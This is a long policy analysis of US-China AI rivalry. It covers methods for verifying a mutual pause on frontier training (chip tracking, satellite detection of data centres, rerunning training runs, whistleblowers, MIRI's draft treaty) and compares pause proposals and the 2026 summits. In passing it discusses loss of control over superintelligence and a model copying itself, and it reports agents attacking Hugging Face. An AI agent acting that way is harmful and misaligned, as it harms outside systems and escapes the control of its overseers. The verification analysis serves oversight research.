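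### How far to trust public documents

The Chinese government uses plans to direct officials and money, while the Party uses *Qiushi* to tell its members how to think about a subject. The English edition of *Global Times* is mainly for foreigners. A warning in *Qiushi* is therefore better evidence of what the leadership takes seriously than a conciliatory speech at an international conference. However, jacquesthibs notes that some readers may take the November article as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

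Qian's warning against mistaking Chinese plans for achievements also applies to safety. The regulator's framework does not prove that a Chinese lab could stop a model from copying itself. Officials also have reasons to sound ambitious, which attracts investment, and responsible, which helps China win support for its proposals on global governance.

In his speech at the World AI Conference in July, Xi said that AI must always remain under human control and, in the same point, opposed "overstretching the national security concept", according to Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026). Optimists can cite this as support for limits on dangerous AI and sceptics as a complaint about export controls, though he probably meant both.

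Decisions that require China to give something up are more informative than its declarations. When Beijing discouraged purchases of the H200, it gave up computing power that could have brought its labs closer to the frontier, and it probably would not have done so if it thought the race would end within a year or two. But the decision only shows what Chinese leaders believed at the time, and they can change their minds faster than China can build chip factories. Military plans are even harder to judge from outside. Bessent said in November that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but no written statement from the talks included this, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* cites an analyst who says that the Chinese military wants AI to help it decide faster than its enemies.

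### A Chinese victory and an American one

The main argument for fearing a Chinese victory is that it could be permanent. Dictatorships have often fallen because soldiers refused to shoot, officials changed sides or a ruler died without a capable heir. Anthropic argues that a government with superintelligence could escape these limits. Such a government could also detect opposition before it became organised. If it also held a decisive strategic advantage, no free country would remain to help dissidents or show that people could live differently. The regime might then last for as long as its system of control worked.

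The Common Sense's *Beijing Looks to Hard-Wire Party Values into AI Systems* predicts that job searches, education tools and news feeds in China will reward conformity and subtly punish dissent, and warns that China could export the system. CAISI found in 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Party narratives four times as often as American models did. Herman, in an article for the Hudson Institute, argues that Beijing wants to replace liberal principles with its own "totalitarian template". Censorship at home is good evidence of how the Party would use AI on its own citizens, but weaker evidence that it would try to govern everyone else in the same way. If it did try, people living under its power could not stop it.

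One reply is that an uncontrolled superintelligence would be equally bad for everyone, whoever built it. This reduces the importance of who wins without removing it. Suppose that either country would lose control with probability p, that a safe American victory is worth 1 and that a safe Chinese victory is worth v. The American victory is then better by

(1 − p)(1 − v).

With v = 0.3 and a 30% risk for each side, the difference is 0.49. If the risk is 90% for each side, the difference is only 0.07. So the easier someone thinks it is to control superintelligence, the more they should care which country builds it. The difference grows if China would be more careless. With a 30% risk for America and 60% for China, it rises from 0.49 to 0.58.

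Another reply is that people exaggerate the difference between the US and China. Both use AI for surveillance and military planning, and both governments press their companies to stay ahead. Chinese officials have lately talked about human control at least as often as Trump has. But even allowing for American abuses, it matters that Americans can vote out their government, sue it and criticise it in the press, while Chinese citizens have no comparable protection.

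The more serious doubt is whether American institutions would survive an American victory. Those institutions depend on people who can refuse illegal orders, and AI could replace such people in Washington as well as in Beijing. If this danger lowers the value of a safe American victory from 1 to 0.9, the difference in value between the two victories in the first example above falls from 0.49 to 0.42. An American victory is still clearly better on these numbers, but someone who thought victory would probably lead to dictatorship in either country would put the difference much lower.

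Supporters of the race can answer that it is better to start with courts and elections than without them. That is a good reason to prefer an American victory, but the value of that victory depends on what Americans do beforehand. Congress has not yet decided who may give orders to a superintelligence and who can check those orders. A pause could give it time to do so. A race that put the technology in the hands of a few officials before such a law existed would weaken the main reason for wanting America to win.

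## Whether a mutual pause could be verified

A mutual pause would spare America and China a race only if each could check that the other had stopped. Matheny, who heads RAND, doubted that anyone could broker such a pause, but researchers at RAND and elsewhere have since worked out in some detail how inspectors might verify one.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, divide the task into four parts. Inspectors have to confirm that:

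1. the large computations a country declares are what it claims they are;
2. those computations obey the rules;
3. its known data centres are not doing undeclared work as well;
4. it has no large hidden data centres.

A country that wants to cheat needs to defeat only one of these checks, so the system is about as strong as the weakest one. All four concern chips and their use, but a long pause would also require limits on research, because better algorithms let developers build stronger models with the same chips.

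### Counting the chips

The simplest tool is a registry in which every owner reports the number, type and location of its AI chips. Inspectors compare these reports with manufacturers' sales records to find missing chips. A registry reveals where data centres are, which could help an enemy choose targets, but America and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were.

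There is no international registry of AI chips yet, but existing records cover most of them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.1 million to China as a whole. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, but about a million chips might stay unaccounted for. Less is known about where the chips are. Epoch has identified the sites of only 15% of them, though it looked only for the largest data centres.

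New chips are easier to track. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could track each chip from the factory to the data centre. But TSMC's records don't cover what SMIC makes for Huawei, so foreign inspectors would have to work inside Chinese factories. If they missed 5% of the 1.5 million chips that Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026, the untracked chips would be equivalent to 44,000 H100s.

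Export controls give governments a reason to develop some of these methods now. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates video inspection of data centres as relatively established and intrusive only while inspectors set it up. Audits of how much computing a cloud company provides to each customer would be new and more intrusive. America's November rule on renting chips to Chinese companies will be hard to enforce without audits of this kind. Inspectors could later use the same methods to verify an AI agreement.

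### Looking for hidden data centres

A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and has to get rid of the same amount of heat. It usually needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look odd beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program by Joshua Clymer that looks for data centres in satellite images. The program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in his sample but missed all four that were below that size.

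Satellites already exist, need no permission from the country below and reveal few secrets, but they can't show what a large data centre is computing or find a small one. A data centre with 1,000 H100-equivalents has cooling equipment that looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits into a 12-metre container.

Electricity records are of limited use for finding data centres. A steady load of 10 megawatts stands out, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run day and night. The records would expose little about a company's AI work, but foreign inspectors would need the utilities' cooperation to see them. Inspectors could then visit suspicious sites to check, for example, whether a smelter had been converted into a data centre.

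These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide a site. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a state secretly running a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. Their threshold of 10,000 for reliable satellite detection comes from a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

### Checking what the chips are doing

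On-site inspectors can easily confirm that chips are switched off, and doing so reveals almost nothing secret. But people would want to keep using existing models during a pause, so inspectors would also have to distinguish running a model from training one.

Connecting chips with slow network cables could help verify a pause, because conventional training moves far more data between chips than ordinary use does. This method has become less reliable as developers have turned to reinforcement learning, in which a model generates practice attempts in much the same way as it answers customers' questions. A country might generate these attempts on chips that inspectors had approved for ordinary use, then do the rest of the training elsewhere.

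Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* proposed combining chip tracking with a way to check declared training runs. The developer would keep its code, its data and a series of snapshots of the model, and inspectors would rerun randomly chosen stretches of the run to see whether they got the same results. If 10% of the record were false, 30 random checks would have a 96% chance of including at least one false stretch.

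Rerunning declared work can expose a false declaration, but it can't reveal work that was never declared. Baker and colleagues would use power meters and other sensors to estimate a site's total computing and compare that with the amount declared. Violations smaller than the margin of error could still go undetected. If the estimate were uncertain by 5%, the operator of a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could conceal the work of 5,000.

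Inspectors would also need the developer's model and data to rerun any computation, and these are among its most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest using small computing clusters that both countries can guard and that would reveal only the result of the check. Nobody has yet built such a system for an international agreement. Researchers must also find ways to handle chips that give slightly different results each time and to detect data designed to fool the test.

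Network taps would copy the data that chips exchange and compare it with the declared work. This data could reveal nearly everything a developer does, so the analysis would have to happen inside similarly protected machines. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) instead proposes monitoring the link between a data centre and the outside world, without a processor that both sides must trust. This would produce raw evidence for later checks, but it would not find undeclared chips.

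In principle, security features built into the chips could do much of this checking by logging a chip's work and blocking unapproved software. Nvidia and Huawei have implemented or announced a related feature called Confidential Computing, which can let one party test another's model and see only the result. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried this with Anthropic. But Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break the current versions, and each country would have to trust chips that its rival may have designed.

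Better chips will take years to develop and install. A 2024 study by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers estimated that it would take two to five years to develop features that could resist a capable state that feared being caught, though weaker versions might be ready in months. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) saw little progress in the following year. They think that adding the features to existing chips might take another one or two years, for a total of three to seven, and that replacing the chips might take about four, for a total of six to nine.

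### People who might talk

Whistleblower programmes could start much sooner, since they need no new technology. An insider can report any kind of violation, including research that leaves no trace in a data centre. Inspectors can also interview staff and check their accounts for inconsistencies. Insiders might also reveal unrelated secrets, so both methods need confidential channels and narrow rules about what people may disclose.

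How well whistleblowing works depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Suppose each member of a secret project has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. A project with 199 members, the number of authors on DeepSeek's V3 paper, would have a 63% chance of exposure within a year, and one with 20 members would have about a 10% chance. A government could choose especially loyal people and threaten their families, so the real chances might be much lower, particularly in China.

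### The MIRI draft agreement

The most complete draft agreement for a mutual pause is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It is written for a coalition led by the United States and China and would last for decades if necessary. MIRI is not neutral about the danger, and its *Summary* (2026) calls catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods.

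The draft limits training by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a run uses:

- **Above 10²⁴ FLOP:** banned. DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as many.
- **From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP:** allowed only with written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who check that the developer uses approved methods.
- **Below 10²² FLOP:** allowed without approval.
- **Further training of models that existed before the agreement:** banned above 10²³ FLOP.

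Every cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. The next table combines the draft's timetable for finding clusters with Koopmanschap and Barten's description of how clusters of each size look from outside.

| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Appearance from outside | Deadline for finding them |
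|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Very large site, hard to hide | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Unusual cooling equipment | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Like a hospital or hotel | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Fits in a shipping container | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Smaller still | Year 2 |

This timetable assumes that states track large clusters and train inspectors before the agreement starts. It also conflicts with the main text, which gives countries 120 days to collect every cluster above the limit, including those the timetable allows two years to find.

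The limit of 16 unmonitored H100s works better for the ban on new large models than for the ban on improving existing ones. An owner with 16 of these chips would need two years to violate the ban on new models, but only about 73 days to violate the ban on improvements. People could therefore secretly improve open-weight models, though not by much on so few chips.

The draft also restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, training spread across many sites, and more efficient AI chips. It permits work on narrow applications such as medical diagnosis. To enforce the restrictions, officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Whistleblowers and their families could claim asylum abroad.

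If one country suspected another of cheating, it could ask for a challenge inspection, and the accused country would have to open the site within 24 hours. But the draft requires consensus on its Executive Council, whose only members at first are America and China, so either could veto an inspection of itself. Its rival could treat a veto as a sign of guilt and rely on its own intelligence services, but that is much weaker than a right to enter the site.

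Penalties range from measures such as sanctions to cyberattacks and military strikes on data centres. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up its large clusters and could still be attacked if it then pursued superintelligence. These threats might deter a small state, but against a nuclear power they would carry the same risk of war as the plan by Hendrycks and his co-authors to deter a race through sabotage.

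Other proposals are less strict. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight, one of which Koopmanschap co-wrote. Four of them limit new training runs, with limits ranging from MIRI's 10²⁴ FLOP to 10²⁷ FLOP. The other four set no limit and focus on verification methods. These include the paper by Baker and colleagues and a 2025 report by Ben Harack and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The Oxford report covers most of the methods above, including factory inspections, chip registries, satellites and whistleblowers.

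A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents would break a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about a day, but would need over three years to break one of 10²⁷. The higher limit is therefore far easier to enforce, but it would allow a three-month run on 100,000 H100s, so it would do little to stop models from improving.

### Better algorithms and hidden research

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. Suppose a dangerous model takes three months to train on 100,000 H100-equivalents today. If algorithms kept improving at that rate, developers could train it in the same time on 33,000 after one year, 11,000 after two and 3,700 after three. Soon after the second year, the cluster would be too small for satellites to find reliably.

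Progress can also come in jumps. One study that Scher and colleagues cite credits the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with a 7.2-fold saving on its own. A similar invention would use up most of the tenfold margin in this example at once.

The main reply is to limit research. If limits halved the rate of improvement, the margin would last about four years instead of two. A halt to large training runs would slow research somewhat anyway, since researchers need chips to test ideas. Baker and colleagues still doubt that anyone could keep a given ability out of reach forever, and would use the time to prepare defences.

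Research is much harder to detect than training. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that only hundreds of them are critical to frontier work. Officials could track that many people. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers might develop a different approach to AI without being noticed. Bans on publication and funding would slow such work but would not reveal all of it.

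AI has made this problem worse since the 2025 draft, which said that running existing models did not obviously contribute much to AI research, so inspectors could concentrate on training. METR estimates that AI now speeds up Anthropic's progress considerably, so an approved data centre could spend a pause using approved models to invent better algorithms. To prevent this, inspectors would have to know what people ask the models to do, which would expose far more private information than a check for training. AI companies already monitor use this way to catch some kinds of misuse, but monitoring a rival state's researchers would be much harder.

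### Dispersed chips and reluctant states

A country could hide a large project by dividing it among many sites too small to attract attention. Under the draft, linked chips count as one cluster even if they are in different places, but inspectors would have to find the link. Splitting up the work makes training slower and less efficient, and each additional site needs staff and equipment, which gives investigators more people to question and more purchases to trace.

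Smuggling adds to the uncertainty, because Epoch's high estimate of the number of chips smuggled into China is more than five times its low estimate. Beijing could order owners to declare smuggled chips, but America would still wonder whether Beijing had hidden some. China would have similar doubts about America, which has far more chips that it could hide.

States may refuse to admit foreign inspectors because they could steal model weights or learn about military work. The draft allows more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors at sensitive sites. This would make the draft more acceptable to states, but it would weaken the checks at the sites where a government would be most likely to hide something.

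Rivals have sometimes accepted intrusive inspections as part of arms control. America and the Soviet Union agreed to hundreds of inspections under the START I treaty. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles let inspectors watch the gates of former missile factories around the clock, weigh the vehicles that left and x-ray some of them. But the inspectors could not enter the factories, and the treaty eventually collapsed after America accused Russia of cheating. Inspectors would also find a forbidden computation harder to recognise than a missile.

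### Which pauses could be checked soon

A halt of six or 12 months to the largest training runs would be the easiest pause to check. Inspectors could visit known sites, confirm that the main training clusters were switched off, and monitor the rest with cameras and power meters. Satellites and intelligence agencies could look for large undeclared sites. Such a halt would be close to the limited deal Bostrom suggested.

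The number of inspectors needed seems manageable. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, many of which don't do AI work. America's nuclear regulator keeps two inspectors at each commercial power plant. The same staffing at every data centre would require about 670 to 2,650 people. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors over 700 nuclear facilities. Scher and colleagues would have America and China pay for verification but don't estimate the cost. The income lost from idle chips could easily exceed the inspectors' salaries.

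Verifying a short pause would only require detecting violations large enough to matter before it ended. If a frontier training run takes three months on 100,000 H100-equivalents, a hidden cluster of 10,000 would need 30 months at today's efficiency. It could improve an existing model sooner, but probably could not overtake the leader within a year. A hidden cluster of 100,000 could finish the run in three months, so confidence in a short pause depends mainly on whether a state could conceal a site that large.

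Pacing is harder to verify between rivals. Inspectors must see what a company does with its models internally to check compliance with Amodei's waiting period. Embedded evaluators might be able to do this at American companies that cooperate. Chinese evaluators at Anthropic, or American ones at DeepSeek, would need access to the work each country most wants to protect.

No existing system could reliably check a pause of many years, or a ban on AI research by small groups. Progress in algorithms could make dangerous training runs hard to find after about two years, while secure chips would take at least three years to develop and install. Governments could reduce this gap by paying for the chips before they agree on a pause, or by limiting research effectively enough to delay the point when training runs become hard to find.

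## Unilateral, conditional and mutual pause proposals

Inspectors could probably verify a short halt to the largest training runs, but only once America and China had agreed to one. How far the rival-state objection applies to a proposal therefore depends on who would stop before an agreement was reached and what they would do if none was.

### How a pause could begin

The objection that a pause would hand the lead to a rival applies best to a country that stops alone and stays stopped whatever its rivals do. A country could instead slow down by no more than its lead, as Amodei wants democracies to do, and then no rival should overtake it if it has measured the lead correctly. It could also stop first, invite its rival to join and resume if the rival refused, though it would lose ground while it waited for an answer.

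Under a conditional or mutual pause, America would not fall behind while waiting for others to stop. In a conditional pause, a country promises to stop if others do. In a mutual pause, it carries on until a verified treaty takes effect and everyone stops on the same day. Opponents of these policies therefore have to argue that China would cheat or would never sign.

A promise to stop if others do needs careful wording. If America and China each promise to stop once the other has stopped, both can keep their word forever without stopping. The promises have to take effect when everyone has made them, or on an agreed date. Arms control treaties often contain such a clause. Requiring every country to join first protects each from stopping alone, but it also lets any one of them block the pause. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, for example, takes effect only after 44 named countries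 ratify it, and it is still not in force because several never have.

Some conditions concern a model's safety rather than what rivals do. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes a checkpoint system that Amodei has suggested. A developer whose model reached a set capability level would need evidence of particular safety properties before going further. If that evidence took years to produce and only democracies had adopted the checkpoints, the system would become a unilateral pause.

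### What the main proposals ask

The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not stop voluntarily. The Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. It doesn't specify who should impose the ban or what should happen if one country refuses, so people with opposing views about China can sign it.

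PauseAI mainly asks for an international pause under a treaty that China would have to sign, and MIRI's draft agreement depends on America and China leading it together. In a statement quoted by Astral Codex Ten, David Krueger, an AI researcher who spoke at recent protests for a pause, says he wants company leaders to agree to a conditional pause first, then America and China, then the rest of the world.

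In November 2026, according to VOA, the Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari wrote that Congress must "pause advanced AI development" and ban superintelligence, and that this could not wait until 2027. The AI Futures Project also wants America to pause as soon as possible, as a first step towards a deal with China.

| Proposal | What it asks for | Who would act | If China refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
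| 2023 letter | Six-month halt to training models stronger than GPT-4 | All AI labs, or governments if the labs would not | Not stated |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Ban until there is scientific consensus and public support | Not stated | Not stated |
| PauseAI | International pause under a treaty | Governments, including China's | No treaty |
| MIRI | Halt lasting decades if necessary | A coalition led by America and China | The draft assumes that China takes part |
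| Krueger | Conditional pause | Companies, then America and China, then everyone | No country stops alone |
| Ansari | Pause, and a ban on superintelligence | Congress | Not stated |
| AI Futures Project | Immediate pause, then a negotiated slowdown | America, then China too | Resume as slowly as the lead allows |
| Amodei | Slower progress, without a halt | Companies in democracies, then other states | Slow down by no more than the lead |

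### "Almost nobody wants a unilateral pause"

Scott Alexander's mock dialogue in Astral Codex Ten is the best-known complaint that the objection attacks a unilateral pause, which the people it is aimed at don't support. In the dialogue, a supporter of a pause keeps offering an opponent better arguments: that China might refuse to sign, or might sign and cheat, that the world might lose the benefits of AI, or that people might lose their chatbots. The supporter has an answer to each and admits that China's agreement is far from certain, but the opponent ignores all this. Alexander says that anyone who thinks someone is demanding a unilateral pause has a responsibility to name that person.

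His complaint is accurate about many campaigners, since PauseAI, MIRI and Krueger all want China to stop too. Senator Rounds and Eric Schmidt made much the same mistake as the opponent in the dialogue when they answered the 2023 letter, which asked for a pause by "all key actors".

But some people now want America to stop first. The AI Futures Project does, though it would have America resume development if talks failed. Ansari called for action by Congress, which can't bind Chinese labs, and her post didn't make the pause depend on Beijing. PauseAI's website has also urged individual countries to act immediately. Alexander's reply therefore describes the final aim of these campaigns more accurately than the first step some of them would take.

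American campaigners can also influence American companies and politicians far more easily than Chinese ones. Krueger says he concentrates on America because China has shown more interest in slowing down and regulating. An American law passed before any treaty would restrain only companies within its reach. Amodei's proposed waiting period is unilateral in this sense, and simulations suggest that it could shorten America's lead by a few months. Supporters of such measures have to argue that America can tolerate the loss, even if they really want a treaty. That is plausible for a short waiting period but much harder to show for an indefinite halt.

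Another rejoinder is that a mutual pause may be impossible to get. Anyone who supports only a mutual pause is in practice willing to let the race continue until there is a deal. This position can't hand China the lead, but it may not make anyone safer either. Alexander's supporter proposes that America and China use the time to agree on red lines that would trigger a pause, and on green lines describing the control methods they would need before resuming. They could then act quickly if an accident alarmed both governments.

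Such preparations would barely reduce America's lead, so the objection hardly applies to them. But an accident might not persuade anyone to pause. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, which looked like the kind of warning that supporters of a pause had been expecting. Two months later the two governments agreed to tell each other about such incidents, but neither agreed to slow down.

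### Pausing first

The AI Futures Project has the most explicit plan for a pause that begins before any agreement. Lifland sets it out in his reply to Amodei's November essay:

1. America pauses AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that it is serious.
2. It then tries very hard to negotiate an international slowdown.
3. If the talks fail and the Chinese Communist Party seems determined to race to superintelligence come what may, America resumes, but as slowly as it can without losing to China. Meanwhile it looks for ways to slow China down.

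The third step is close to Amodei's position. He and Lifland both want America to stay ahead of a China that won't cooperate, but Amodei would not pause first to seek a deal.

Pausing during negotiations would use up the lead that America would need if the talks failed. If America started seven months ahead and China kept advancing at America's former pace, four months of talks would cut the lead to three months, leaving less time for caution afterwards. Arms talks often take much longer. The first agreement to limit American and Soviet long-range missiles took two and a half years to negotiate.

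If America paused during talks, China would have a reason to stall, because every month would help it catch up. Its leaders could sound interested without intending to sign, and Washington would have to use diplomacy and spying to judge whether they were determined to race. A deadline would help, for example if America paused for three months and extended the pause only if China had shut down its largest training clusters by then and let inspectors confirm it.

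A pause is only useful as a signal if Beijing can see it. Outsiders couldn't check Anthropic's delay to its training run in 2026, and a Chinese official would have even less reason to believe in a secret halt at four or five American companies. America could let foreign inspectors confirm that its biggest clusters were idle. It would also have to sacrifice something, because otherwise Beijing would learn little about its intentions. But if America gave up its whole lead, it would have less to offer in return for Chinese restraint.

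This approach has both succeeded and failed with nuclear testing. In June 1963, President Kennedy announced that America would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Within two months, America, Britain and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning such tests. In August 1985, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev stopped all Soviet nuclear tests and invited America to do the same. America kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987.

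Kennedy asked for less than Gorbachev did. Under Kennedy's proposal, both sides could continue testing underground, and each could detect the other's atmospheric tests from far away. A halt to all AI research and development is more like Gorbachev's offer, since it asks the rival to stop all its work and is hard to check from outside. A halt to only the largest training runs would be closer to Kennedy's. The failure of Gorbachev's offer did the Soviet Union little harm, because 18 months without tests left its existing weapons intact. If AI is close to improving itself, a failed offer could harm America much more.

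### What China would gain from a deal

Alexander's supporter says China has a stronger incentive than America to pause because China is losing the race. That argument depends on how a pause would affect each country's chance of winning later.

The table shows what a mutual pause is worth to America and to China, depending on America's chance of coming first once the pause ends. It uses the numbers from the first break-even calculation, in which a rival's safe victory is worth 0.3, America wins the race 90% of the time and the winner has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe. It also assumes that China values the outcomes in the same way and that the pause cuts the risk to 10% for both countries.

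| | America's score | China's score |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 0.65 | 0.26 |
| Both pause, America's chance rises to 100% | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Both pause, America's chance stays at 90% | 0.84 | 0.33 |
| Both pause, America's chance falls to 70% | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Both pause, America's chance falls to 50% | 0.59 | 0.59 |

If the pause doesn't change each country's odds of coming first, both scores rise by the same proportion, and China's incentive is no stronger than America's. China's incentive is stronger only if the pause lets it catch up. But if China catches up completely, America does worse than it would by racing. On these numbers, America should agree as long as its chance of coming first stays above about 60%, and China should agree however the odds change.

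The range of deals that both countries would accept is much narrower if both consider racing fairly safe. If racing carries a 5% risk and a pause cuts it to 2%, America needs to keep at least an 86% chance of winning, and China won't agree to a deal that gives America more than a 92% chance. Estimates of China's lag made in the same month have differed by several months, so the two sides could easily disagree about whether a particular deal falls in that range. Persuading both governments of the danger may therefore do more to bring about an agreement than cleverly drafting its terms.

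The rules of the pause would also affect the odds of both countries agreeing to it. A halt to all large training runs would leave China's best models five to eight months behind America's for as long as it lasted. A ceiling at the level of today's best American model would let Chinese labs keep training until they reached it. Beijing would have good reason to suspect that a halt was meant to preserve American dominance, and Washington would see the ceiling as favoring China.

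After a long pause, how many chips each country had would probably matter more than a lead of a few months in models. America would probably add chips much faster than China during the pause, so a Chinese negotiator who expected it to end would probably ask for limits on American chip purchases or more chips for China.

### Export controls as a bargaining tool

Beijing already wants more access to chips, so Washington has something to offer in return for restraint. The Korea Times' *Trump hails 'truly great friendship' with Xi* (2026) lists looser export limits on advanced chips among Xi's aims for the September summit. After the May summit in Beijing, CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) concluded that China was trying to gain time and prevent new American tariffs and export controls.

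Some American concessions would be worth little to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese companies had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the best chip they could buy with a licence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Chipmaking equipment would be far more valuable to China, but America couldn't take it back if China broke the deal.

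Letting Chinese labs rent advanced chips abroad may be the best concession America could offer. The labs relied heavily on such rentals until America restricted them in November. America could allow them again for work that a pause permitted, then withdraw access within days if inspectors found a violation. Labs would keep any models they had already trained, so America would have to monitor how they used the chips.

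Such concessions will lose value as China makes more chips of its own. Trump said in November that he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling none. But he said China would make its own if America didn't sell to it, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). If he is right, America can get more in return for relaxing its controls now than in five years.

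The controls can also make an agreement less likely, and they already give Beijing a reason to distrust Amodei's plan. Lifland's plan to slow China if talks fail could push Beijing towards a deal, but only if its leaders believe that America would ease the pressure once they agreed. The American government has repeatedly changed which chips China may buy, and KJZZ describes a split between Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who has favoured sales, and the more hawkish Bessent. Chinese leaders could reasonably doubt that any promise about chips would last.

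America similarly worries that if it supplied chips under a deal that later collapsed, China would resume the race in a stronger position. Small exchanges would reduce this risk. For example, America could let China rent a limited amount of computing power for each month that China kept its largest clusters idle.

### The summits of 2026

According to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026), American and Chinese officials held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, while Trump was still rejecting guardrails in public. On 24 September, as Xi began his state visit to Washington, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and he said that this was China's position too. He almost certainly meant that he wanted no new rules, though his words could literally describe a freeze. Xi spoke of a shared responsibility to keep AI under human control.

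The summit produced two agreements on AI, one to hold a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and the other to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical. The Americans promised the next exchange "by November" and the Chinese "in November". The Americans also used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", where the Chinese wrote "AI".

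The White House didn't say when the incident channel would open, as the Greek outlet InfoCom noted, or which incidents the two sides would report. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country could trigger a report. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA he expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Triolo added that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents.

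The November exchange was probably the meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen on the 19th. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) interpreted the announcement that way. Nine days before the meeting, Bessent said it would advance the dialogue. He also expected the two countries to share methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

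Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in military decisions, but TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how this would work or how anyone would monitor it. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" and joked that superintelligence "may be too super". KJZZ calls the announcement a new move for him but found no details of what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate them.

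### Incidents and restraint

None of these agreements requires either country to train fewer or weaker models. An incident channel helps rivals avoid mistaking an accident for an attack, even if both are developing AI as fast as they can. The rule on military decisions limits how armed forces use AI, so a lab could build superintelligence without breaking it. America and the Soviet Union set up their nuclear hotline in 1963 but did not limit their long-range missiles until 1972.

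The American government has been explicit that it won't slow down. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) quotes an interview in which the Treasury secretary said that America "must stay ahead" in the race and that agreeing on human control of military operations had nothing to do with competition. He also said that the best defence against attacks using Chinese models was for American labs to keep working at the frontier. Trump repeated that whoever wins in superintelligence wins at the press conference where he announced the joint guardrails. He said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations" for safety, but he ruled out any that would destroy trillions of dollars of value, which a long pause might well do.

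China hasn't publicly offered to slow down. Xi appealed to Trump in Shenzhen to keep AI under human control, which is compatible with a pause, but he didn't propose one. Since Washington has never offered Beijing a mutual pause, nobody knows how Xi would answer.

Talks about incidents could still make restraint easier later. When a company has to report dangerous behaviour to its own government, the government gets some of the information it would need to decide when to stop. If American and Chinese experts used the same tests, the two countries could also agree on which results should trigger a pause. But such exchanges might satisfy public demand for action and make leaders less willing to consider anything harder.

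Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that US-China relations allow, VOA reports. His reason is that America is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.
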